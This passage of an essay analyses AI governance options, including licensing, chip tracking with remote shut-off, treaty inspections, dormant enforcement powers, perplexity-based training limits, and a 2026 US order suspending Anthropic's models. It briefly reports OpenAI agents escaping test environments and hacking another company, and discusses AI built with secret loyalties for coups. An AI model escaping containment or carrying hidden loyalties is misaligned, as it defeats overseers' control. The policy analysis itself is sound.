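|---|---|---|---|
| Not collecting | Start collecting | Yes, because none exist | High for the past, low for the future |
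| Early deletion | Order companies to keep data from now on | Yes, if every copy is gone | High for the past, low for the future |
| Yes-or-no outputs | Replace the device, its software or the question | Yes, if nobody stored the raw data | Moderate; higher if a rival state must agree |
| Separate custody | Order the custodian to hand over the data, or replace it | No | Low at home; higher with a foreign co-custodian |
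| Criminal penalties | Repeal the law, pardon offenders or stop prosecuting | No | Low |

Governments can quickly remove legal limits on how data is used, as the United States did with its census. Census data had strong confidentiality rules before the Second World War, but Congress suspended them in March 1942. The Census Bureau supplied figures on where Japanese Americans lived, which helped the army remove them from the West Coast. In 1943 it also gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Congress later restored the protection.

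Criminal penalties are still worth having. If enforced, they can deter curious employees and corrupt officials, whose misuse of data is probably much more common than a deliberate change of policy. They also force a government that wants to reuse the data to change the law in public, as Singapore's did.

Courts can suspend deletion too. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order lasted about four months and covered chats deleted by users who had no part in the dispute. A court can't make a company preserve data it never collected, which is the main advantage of not collecting data over deleting it later.

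Enforcement does need some old records. Inspectors looking for diverted chips have to compare several years of sales, and those recomputing part of a training run need the developer's saved weights. As a compromise, the developer could keep the records while inspectors hold only the digital fingerprints that Harack and colleagues describe. If a question arises later, the inspectors can ask for a particular file and confirm that nobody has altered it. Officials can't browse records they don't hold, and each request takes some effort and gives the developer a chance to object.

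## Who gains power under each level of control?

Even a monitoring system that never leaks a record and is used only for its intended purpose gives someone power over what other people may do. An official who can refuse a licence has power over a company even when the refusal is honest and correct. The extent of that power depends on what the official can stop, and on whether the people affected can appeal in time or take their business elsewhere. The American government's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show how quickly a veto can take effect.

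### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was recalling.

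No statute requires a licence to release a model, but export law gave the Commerce Department a substitute. With an "is informed" letter, the department can require one company to get an export licence, immediately and without public consultation. Officials had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension to AI models novel, because the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), found the legal basis plausible but called the letter "standardless".

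The government and Anthropic disagree about the danger. According to the government's account, as relayed by Rozenshtein, a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds a view from inside the government that Anthropic could have avoided the order by engaging more deeply. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. People close to the matter told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that agencies within the same department had tested and approved Fable days before its release.

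Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a danger, but a rival without such a stake might invent one. Any licensing office will receive tips from companies that would profit if it acted on those tips.

On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). "Alignment" here could mean a repaired safeguard or something much broader.

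The order probably also influenced a company it did not cover. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Officials reportedly approved a broad launch about 12 days later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a request is no longer voluntary when the last company to resist one lost its best products overnight. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and has a motive to criticise this administration, but OpenAI confirmed the request. In a CNBC report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

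The White House completed its framework for testing new models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that the big companies had read the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Membership of the trusted-partner programme is valuable because it gives access to models before their public release, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about it. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could, for example, secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other party's.

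A separate dispute began in February, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to back down over concerns that the military could use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the label was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different rule. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some national-security tasks.

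None of this proves that the government issued the export order in bad faith. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But when a government publishes neither its criteria nor its evidence, outsiders can't tell a justified order from a vindictive one. The courts were also too slow to help much, taking six months or more to rule on the Pentagon's label, while the export controls lasted only 18 days.

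### What each level lets its controllers decide

Licensing gives officials a veto over products and protects approved developers from unapproved competitors. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology could become the most powerful group in the world. Approved developers would also gain power over the public. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that a few dominant providers would set the limits of acceptable speech in everyone's conversations with AI. A job applicant could also be rejected everywhere if all employers used the same hiring model.

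Compute reporting gives officials early knowledge of every large project, but that knowledge is of little use unless they can also apply pressure. OpenAI had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch, and the request for a limited release followed. A reporting office with no other powers could only have read the plans, but it would have something close to a veto if its colleagues could send an "is informed" letter.

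With chip tracking, nearly all the power comes from remote authorisation, since a location check can't stop a chip. A buyer that spends $1.45 billion on 29,000 H100s with one-week licences could lose the use of all of them within a week of a diplomatic quarrel. Foreign users experienced a milder version of this in June, when a Trump administration order cut them off from Anthropic's most powerful AI. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) lists governments among those users. They could still use other companies' models, including open-weight ones on their own machines, but an off switch in the chips would remove that option too.

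Inspection under the draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge of every other country. Their Executive Council could change the training limits, and a country like India or France would have to follow rules it had no vote on. Scher and colleagues expect to add other powerful states later, but they want few members so that the council can respond quickly. Countries that stayed outside would face export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort the coalition could disrupt their AI projects. The need for consensus gives smaller countries some protection, but only when the two superpowers disagree, because neither could use the council against them alone.

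The narrow form of monitoring individuals gives officials power over a few tens of thousands of researchers, who are also best able to tell the public that a government's own AI is unsafe or that the government's warnings are exaggerated. The widest form gives the state power over its opponents. If cameras are good enough to stop the lone attackers Bostrom worries about, the state can also use them to find people planning an illegal strike or a banned demonstration that half the country supports.

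### Less monitoring can mean more power

The order to Anthropic didn't require monitoring anyone, yet it took a product away from users around the world. The table compares the number of people watched under each arrangement with the power it gives the controllers. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Arrangement | People watched | Who gains power | Power gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensing developers | Staff of a dozen companies | Licensing officials and approved developers | High |
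| 2. Compute reporting | Staff and large customers of dozens of companies | The office that receives the reports | Low by itself |
| 3. Chip tracking, location only | Chip owners | The state that runs the register | Low |
| 3. Chip tracking with remote shut-off | Chip owners | Whoever renews the chips' licences | Very high |
| 4. Data-centre inspection | Operators and their staff | The United States and China | High |
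| 5. Monitoring researchers | Tens of thousands | Officials who define forbidden research | Moderate |
| 5. Monitoring everyone | Whole populations | The police and whoever commands them | Very high |
| International monopoly | Owners of large clusters | The monopoly and its leading members | Very high |

The monopoly in the last row comes from Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), who compare ways to govern military technologies in the Oxford paper *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They find a strong precedent for only one multilateral arrangement, a nonproliferation treaty combined with rules on use. Verified restrictions on development would address more risks, but the paper identifies no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They therefore reconsider an idea from the early nuclear age, in which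 a single international body would develop the dangerous technology and nobody else could.

In 1946, American officials proposed that a single authority own every uranium mine and enrichment plant. They reasoned that inspectors who found anyone else running one would not need to determine its purpose, because its existence would already be a violation. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

For AI, a monopoly could replace much of the metering and recomputing that the draft treaty requires, depending on what the monopoly owns. If companies kept large clusters for running finished models, inspectors would still have to check that nobody was training on them. They could stop checking only if the monopoly owned those clusters too, and then every country would have to get its most advanced AI from a single supplier. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that less invasive monitoring may mean weaker national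 sovereignty, and they think it is too soon to say which arrangement is most feasible.

An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to world government because people harmed by its policies could not move elsewhere. Under an AI monopoly, unlike a world government, countries would keep their own laws and police, but a company or country that the monopoly treated unfairly would still have no other supplier. The monopoly's members might also have weapons and intelligence tools that nobody else could match.

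### Does control cause tyranny or prevent it?

Howard wrote his essay in reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper that argued for safety standards and licensing. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they could make a pen that can't write a blackmail note. He therefore expects regulators who insist on safety to let the public use models only through a narrow service like ChatGPT. People with full access can study the weights, retrain the model and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. He predicts that anybody who wants power will then try to steal the weights or rise to the top of the companies and agencies that control them.

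He would regulate uses instead. Developers could train and publish models freely, but people who connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, such as a chemical laboratory, would have to disclose it and sometimes pass a safety check first. He argues that most people are not malicious, and that the world is safer if all of them can use the best models to find threats and build defences.

The scramble for trusted-partner status in 2026 fits Howard's prediction fairly well. Two of his assumptions look weaker. He says developing a model can't be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them, but developers use their models during testing, and an OpenAI agent has already escaped from a test and hacked another company. He also relies on well-meaning people outnumbering attackers. That is enough if defenders can repair the damage from each attack, but it helps little if one attacker in a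 million can cause a catastrophe.

The economist Bryan Caplan worries about governments more than companies. In Econlib (2008), he recalled estimating a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He argued that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could help bring this one about. In Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao. A world government would lack the richer rivals that both countries compared themselves with and competed against.

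Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development is the greater danger to freedom. They write that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology. The treaty would prevent this by stopping anyone from building a superintelligence.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a few people could use AI to take over a country. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. AI that does their work could remove that check. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that the army or government later relies on. Senior officials in an AI project or the government could also keep the best tools for strategy, hacking and weapons design to themselves until they were strong enough to act. The most likely plotters are leaders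 of AI projects, heads of state and military officers, so moving control from companies to the government would change who could attempt a coup but would not remove the risk.

#### What each side has to assume

Howard compares licensing with a world where everyone has full access to the best models. But even without licensing, the leading American companies would keep their weights secret for commercial reasons. Open-weight models trail theirs by four to ten months, so his alternative is realistic only if that lag is too short to give anyone a decisive advantage. As AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months may become a bigger advantage.

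The figure of one to ten people holds only if developers can control the superintelligence they build. Scher and colleagues think developers are unlikely to learn how in time, and if developers fail, nobody would be in charge. Their argument about tyranny should therefore matter most to readers who are more optimistic about control than they are. The figure also assumes that one company gets far ahead of its competitors and that the government leaves it alone. The June order suggests that a president would share control with the company's executives or take it from them, which would change who holds power but hardly increase the number of people.

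A rough calculation can weigh Caplan's warning against the case for a treaty. Scher and colleagues ask what governments should do about a 10% chance of extinction. Suppose a treaty halved that chance. If lasting tyranny were as bad as extinction, the treaty would be worthwhile as long as it added less than five percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If tyranny were half as bad, the limit would be ten points. Caplan's 5% risk of tyranny over a thousand years is about one in 20,000 per year. A treaty that multiplied this yearly risk tenfold for 30 years would add about 1.4 points, well within either limit. It would have to multiply the yearly risk more than thirtyfold to add five points.

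That is possible, because no institution today could govern the world and a treaty might create the beginnings of one. All these inputs are guesses, and Caplan made his long before current AI existed. The calculation mainly shows that someone who accepts his estimate can still favour a temporary treaty, while someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 0.1% probably shouldn't.

Who gains power may depend more on the form of control than on its level. A ban that also binds its enforcers lets them stop others but gives them no superior AI of their own. A licence or a monopoly lets the enforcers choose who gets superior AI, which is much closer to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. The draft treaty's lighter inspection of military sites is a serious weakness because the enforcers could exempt themselves.

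The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows why neither companies nor governments are an obvious choice to hold this power. A company can check the government by refusing to help with mass surveillance, but if it can quietly change a model that an army depends on, it has power that voters never gave it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. No single company could then disable the army, and the government would find it harder to punish a company that refused its requests, though the government could also turn to another provider.

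### Checks on the controllers

Licensing most needs published criteria and fast courts. Four days before June's restrictions ended, OpenAI was still describing the review of new models as something it was working out with the administration. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models but wants a transparent process set by statute, and Rozenshtein also calls on Congress to define the standards. Officials can publish the threshold and the procedure, but they can't publish every test question, because developers could then train their models to pass. Officials can also let outside auditors with security clearances confirm that every company took the same test.

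The Center for American Progress would add compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A prompt hearing matters as much as the right to appeal. A 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last two and a half times as long as the controls on Anthropic did, so a hearing would have to come within days to be much use. In July, Representative Pramila Jayapal raised a related worry about ad hoc enforcement, S&P Global reported. Auditors could address it by publishing how many orders and informal requests each company received each year.

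For compute reports, the simplest check is to separate the office that reads them from the officials who can punish a developer. The office would pass on a report only when the developer had crossed a published threshold, and would keep a log for auditors. This would not have stopped the government from asking OpenAI for a delay, because OpenAI had shown the government the plans directly.

Remote shut-off needs several keyholders in different countries, since one government can give orders to all the keyholders on its own territory. Requiring more signatures to renew a chip's licence makes it harder to keep smuggled chips running but easier to shut down an honest buyer. If there are *n* keyholders and a renewal needs *k* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the chip. With five keyholders and four required signatures, any two keyholders could shut down an honest buyer. With two required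 signatures, four would have to refuse, but any two could keep a smuggler's chips running. With three required signatures, either kind of abuse would require three keyholders to collude.

An inspection regime could let the United States and China settle technical details but require a wider vote before punishing another country. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has 35 members, so it is slower than a council of two but much harder for two governments to control. Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral controls, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards against domestic abuse. The same measures would help protect smaller countries from the two-member council.

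Monitoring of researchers should require warrants from a judge and a law that expires unless legislators renew it. An expiry date forces legislators to debate the law again, which can lead to new limits even when renewal is likely, but it does not guarantee a better result. When Section 702 was due to lapse in April 2024, Congress renewed it with restrictions on the FBI's searches but also widened the programme in other respects.

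These checks are weakest where the state monitors everyone, because the judges who approve the warrants, the legislators who vote on renewal and the auditors who inspect the records would also be wearing the cameras. An official who wanted to keep the system could learn which of them had an affair, a debt or a sick child, and might then win the renewal vote without breaking a rule in public.

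## Can enforcement be built now and used only if needed?

A government that isn't sure strict controls on AI are necessary could still prepare them. Such dormant capacity consists of legal powers, hardware features or staff that officials get ready in advance and use only if a stated condition, the trigger, occurs. The idea appeals to people who fear both dangerous AI and the officials who would police it, because most of the coercion would start only after the trigger.

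Legislators could pass a law that bans large training runs only once a model has reached some level of ability. Officials could keep an up-to-date register of AI chips without restricting how owners use them. Chip makers could include verification features but leave them turned off, and inspectors could rehearse visits at companies that volunteer.

The United States already has a crude example of an enforcement power held in reserve. In June 2026, an "is informed" letter cut users off from Anthropic's newest models. The power to send it existed beforehand, but no published condition limited when officials could use it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would at least require an "imminent catastrophic risk", though this leaves a great deal to one official's judgement.

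### Which parts take years to build?

A frightened legislature can pass a law within weeks, as Congress did after the September 11 attacks. Nobody can design, test and manufacture a new chip that fast, so early preparation matters most for the parts of enforcement that take longest to build. Scher and Thiergart list the mechanisms that need work long before anyone relies on them. The table adds laws and inspectors to their list. The times for those two are rough judgements, as are the last two columns.

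| Part | Time needed | Can it wait unused? | Danger in the wrong hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law with a trigger | Weeks to years, depending on politics | Yes | Depends on the wording |
| Trained inspectors | A year or two | Yes, with practice | Low |
| Register of chips and their supply chain | Should start now | No | Moderate |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Yes | High if they can stop a chip |
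| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including replacing old ones | Yes | High if they can stop a chip |
| Data centre that rival states both trust | Possibly years of joint work | Yes | Low |
| Chips that can only run models | At least 2 years, plus mass production | No, the limit is permanent | Low |
| Protection of weights from the best spies | Possibly many years | No | Low |

A register of AI chips goes out of date unless officials keep updating it. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year, a register that was complete on 1 January will miss half the chips after one year and three-quarters after two, as well as any that owners have resold. Keeping the register ready for use therefore means introducing level 3 now.

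Model weights also need to be secured now. While a model stays in a few buildings, inspectors can monitor all use of it by watching those buildings, but they can't once a copy has been stolen. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the period before any theft may be the only chance to monitor inference.

Chips that can only run models would be too inefficient for training, so data centres that used them would need much less inspection. They would also have no switch for a later government to misuse. Some existing chips come close, because they lack the operations that training needs for its backward pass. Scher and Thiergart expect that a skilled government could get around this, for example by moving the missing steps to other chips. But they think such chips could still be very useful for regulating domestic companies.

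Some preparations could backfire. Scher and Thiergart consider extending export controls so that fewer countries hold AI chips, but warn that this might speed up China's own chip industry. A gentler measure would be tax relief for universities and start-ups that keep their few chips in large data centres. They also advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, which inspectors would later have trouble entering.

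#### A treaty in stages

An appendix to the draft treaty describes how two rival governments could assemble these parts gradually. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would start tracking chips and researching verification. In the second stage, senior officials would get secure lines to each other and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, hardware and data centres but leave out weights and algorithms. Each government would also warn the other before very large training runs.

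The third stage is for negotiating limits and testing ways to verify what chips are doing. The treaty comes into force only in the fourth. The world would then work out how to build superintelligence safely, and build it in the sixth and last stage.

The early stages would be useful even if the treaty never followed, because a government told about a rival's training run is less likely to mistake it for preparation for an attack. But the plan has no dates or test for moving from one stage to the next, so the two governments would advance only when both wanted to, and they might never do so.

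### When is preparation worth the risk?

Suppose that preparing a regime means a loss of 1 unit, that there is a 20% chance the world will need it, and that being unprepared would then mean a loss of 50 units. Preparation avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10 units, for a net expected gain of 9 units.

This leaves out abuse. If abuse would also cost 50, and preparation raises its probability by *a*, the calculation becomes:

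net gain = 9 − 50 × *a*

The gain disappears when *a* reaches 18%. These numbers are invented to illustrate which assumptions matter. Doubling the cost of preparation lowers the limit only to 16%, but the limit falls to 8% if the regime would prevent only half the loss.

A government should test each part of a package separately, because the package can pass this test even though one of its parts fails. Suppose a register and trained inspectors cost 0.5, provide 60% of the protection and add two percentage points to the chance of abuse. Their net gain is 6 − 0.5 − 1 = 4.5. A remote shut-off in every chip costs another 0.5, provides the other 40% and adds ten points, so its net gain is 4 − 0.5 − 5 = −1.5. The whole package still passes with a net gain of 3, but the government would do better without the shut-off.

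### What should set it off?

The event that triggers enforcement has to come early enough for enforcement to work. If officials need nine months to get inspectors into data centres, the trigger must occur at least nine months before anyone trains a dangerous model. It should also be hard for developers to avoid and easy for outsiders to check.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

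After pre-training, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

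OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure about a week earlier. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would stop at an agreed limit until they reached a monitoring milestone, such as a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning. This is a sensible default, because development would stay paused while people argued about the evidence.

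Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained useful for longer than many benchmarks. But companies' figures are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models have a loss of 1.05 per word. If one uses 1.5 tokens per word and the other uses 1.75, their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.6, so only the second breaks a rule against going below 0.65. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would largely solve this.

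#### What perplexity misses

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures. He noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, and warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic's concerns were that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the delay to find better ways of training models.

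A limit on loss could miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If the scores come from Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which the best models have improved by 16.6 points a year, the difference equals about 16 months of progress.

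Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Models with the same perplexity improved by 6.9 points a year on the index, 52% as fast as the best open models overall, which improved by 13.3. A two-year cap would therefore allow about one year's normal progress. Progress could be faster than this, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the methods it left free. Ivanov is also unsure whether his result applies to closed models.

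A limit on perplexity also gives developers a reason to cheat by making their models look worse at prediction than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

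Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better algorithms that the cap stops them from using. Somebody could steal these algorithms, or a company could use them all at once when the cap ended. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even an imperfect limit gains time and could lead to a better standard. That seems right for a voluntary first step, but a criminal law would need a measure that is harder to manipulate.

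As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman do not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe a penalty. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) dismisses their essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. By its own account, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a test environment. The company has therefore shown some willingness to stop, but that was its own decision. OpenAI's proposal describes a trigger, which the staged treaty plan's enforcement scheme lacks, but does not describe any enforcement.

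#### Several triggers, or none?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Many people fear that AI will improve itself faster than anyone can supervise, and the first measure is closer to that fear than perplexity is. The figures come from inside the company, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check them.

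Officials could combine such measures, but each one added raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of three independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 14% (1 − 0.95^3). A sensible rule would therefore be to inspect more closely after one alarm and stop training only after two.

Scher and colleagues doubt that any plan to wait and pause later is safe. Officials might not recognise the danger until a developer had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, and controls on training would then come too late. Meanwhile, chips would keep spreading and governments might start building secret data centres.

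Their argument is very strong against waiting for visible harm. It is weaker against a trigger set well below the danger level, but nobody knows where that level is. A trigger cautious enough to satisfy them would probably have been met already, since their own limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the compute used to train many existing models. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will for a treaty, so for now the realistic choice is between preparing and doing nothing.

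### Have dormant powers worked before?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member has requested one. The United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Syria of violations without using the procedure. After the nerve-agent poisonings in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain asked the treaty's inspectors to test samples there but did not demand entry to a Russian laboratory.

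The political obstacles to requesting an inspection are greater than the legal ones, because the convention's voting rule makes a request hard to block. If inspectors find nothing, the government that made the request looks foolish and invites a similar demand in return. A guilty state may also have time to remove evidence, because up to 108 hours can pass between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site.

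Nobody can tell how many violations the threat of an inspection has prevented. But after almost 30 years without a request, the first would be an extraordinary accusation. An AI treaty could avoid this by requiring inspections of a few randomly chosen sites every year. A visit would then imply no suspicion, and inspectors would stay in practice.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a better trigger. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but a country in the deal could bring them back by reporting a serious violation. They would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China thus agreed in advance to a procedure they could not block. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

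The procedure worked, but late and only in part. Iran had been exceeding the deal's enrichment limits since 2019, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites two months before the Europeans acted. The snapback option was due to expire that October, which probably helped force the decision. Russia and China then joined Iran in calling the renewed sanctions invalid. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020 but failed, because most of the Council held that a country that had left the deal could no longer use the procedure.

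The United States and China might accept a similar rule for AI before either knows who will be accused. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets either country block a challenge inspection of its own territory. A snapback rule would let the inspection go ahead unless both countries voted against it.

#### Emergency powers

National emergency laws are the most common form of dormant capacity, and their record is less encouraging. *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found emergency provisions in about nine out of ten constitutions. It also found that more people died after natural disasters where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

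Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their evidence is a correlation, and countries with powerful executives may be bad at disaster relief for other reasons. An earthquake is also a poor model for an AI emergency, which might last for decades. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that broader powers will produce a better response.

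Emergencies can also be hard to end. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2025. Originally, Congress could end an emergency by a majority vote of both chambers, but the Supreme Court struck down such legislative vetoes in 1983. Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so the default favors keeping an emergency in place, just as it favored restoring the Iran sanctions.

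### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom warns that preparing a system of mass surveillance could create "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a ruler only has to switch on what somebody else has built. In his view, building the system creates this risk even if nobody involved intends to switch it on. A later government might do so, or the system's uses could gradually expand into totalitarian control without any single decision to impose it.

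The risk also grows with time. If each new government has a 2% chance of abusing the system, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is 18.3% (1 − 0.98^10), just over the limit in the earlier example. With a new government every four years, preparations that look worthwhile over a decade might not be worthwhile over 40 years.

The safeguards Bostrom suggests include requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate and showing each official only the information that the task requires. He thinks there may be no fundamental obstacle to a system that is effective and fairly resistant to abuse, but he leaves open whether anyone would achieve it in practice.

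The independent parties could include a foreign government. Scher and colleagues mention an option that their draft does not adopt, in which the United States and China install switches that could permanently shut off each other's large clusters. They also suggest putting important data centres in third countries. Either arrangement would make it harder for a country to leave the treaty and start racing, but would do little to protect citizens from their own police, who could still misuse a list of researchers.

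Legislators can also make a power harder to keep than to start. *The Emergency Constitution*, by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004), proposed that a simple majority could extend an emergency for two or three months. Further extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. This would work well against a government that exaggerates a passing threat. But if the danger from AI lasted, just over a fifth of the legislature could end the controls by voting against an extension while they were still necessary. Legislators could compromise by using the rising majorities for powers over individuals, such as interviews and searches, and ordinary renewal for limits on very large data centres.

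The draft treaty has no expiry date, but its members would hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, among other conditions. Those conditions are sensible but vague, and either superpower could refuse to agree that they had been met.

Chips don't change when a law lapses, so the hardware needs its own safeguards. Designers could include a one-time fuse that permanently disables a chip's shut-off feature if legislators decline to renew it. They could also leave out the most dangerous part and keep only a tested design for it, so that putting it into use would take a year of manufacturing instead of just a signed order. That delay would give courts and voters time to object, but the part would be ready in time only if the warning of a dangerous model came more than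 a year ahead.
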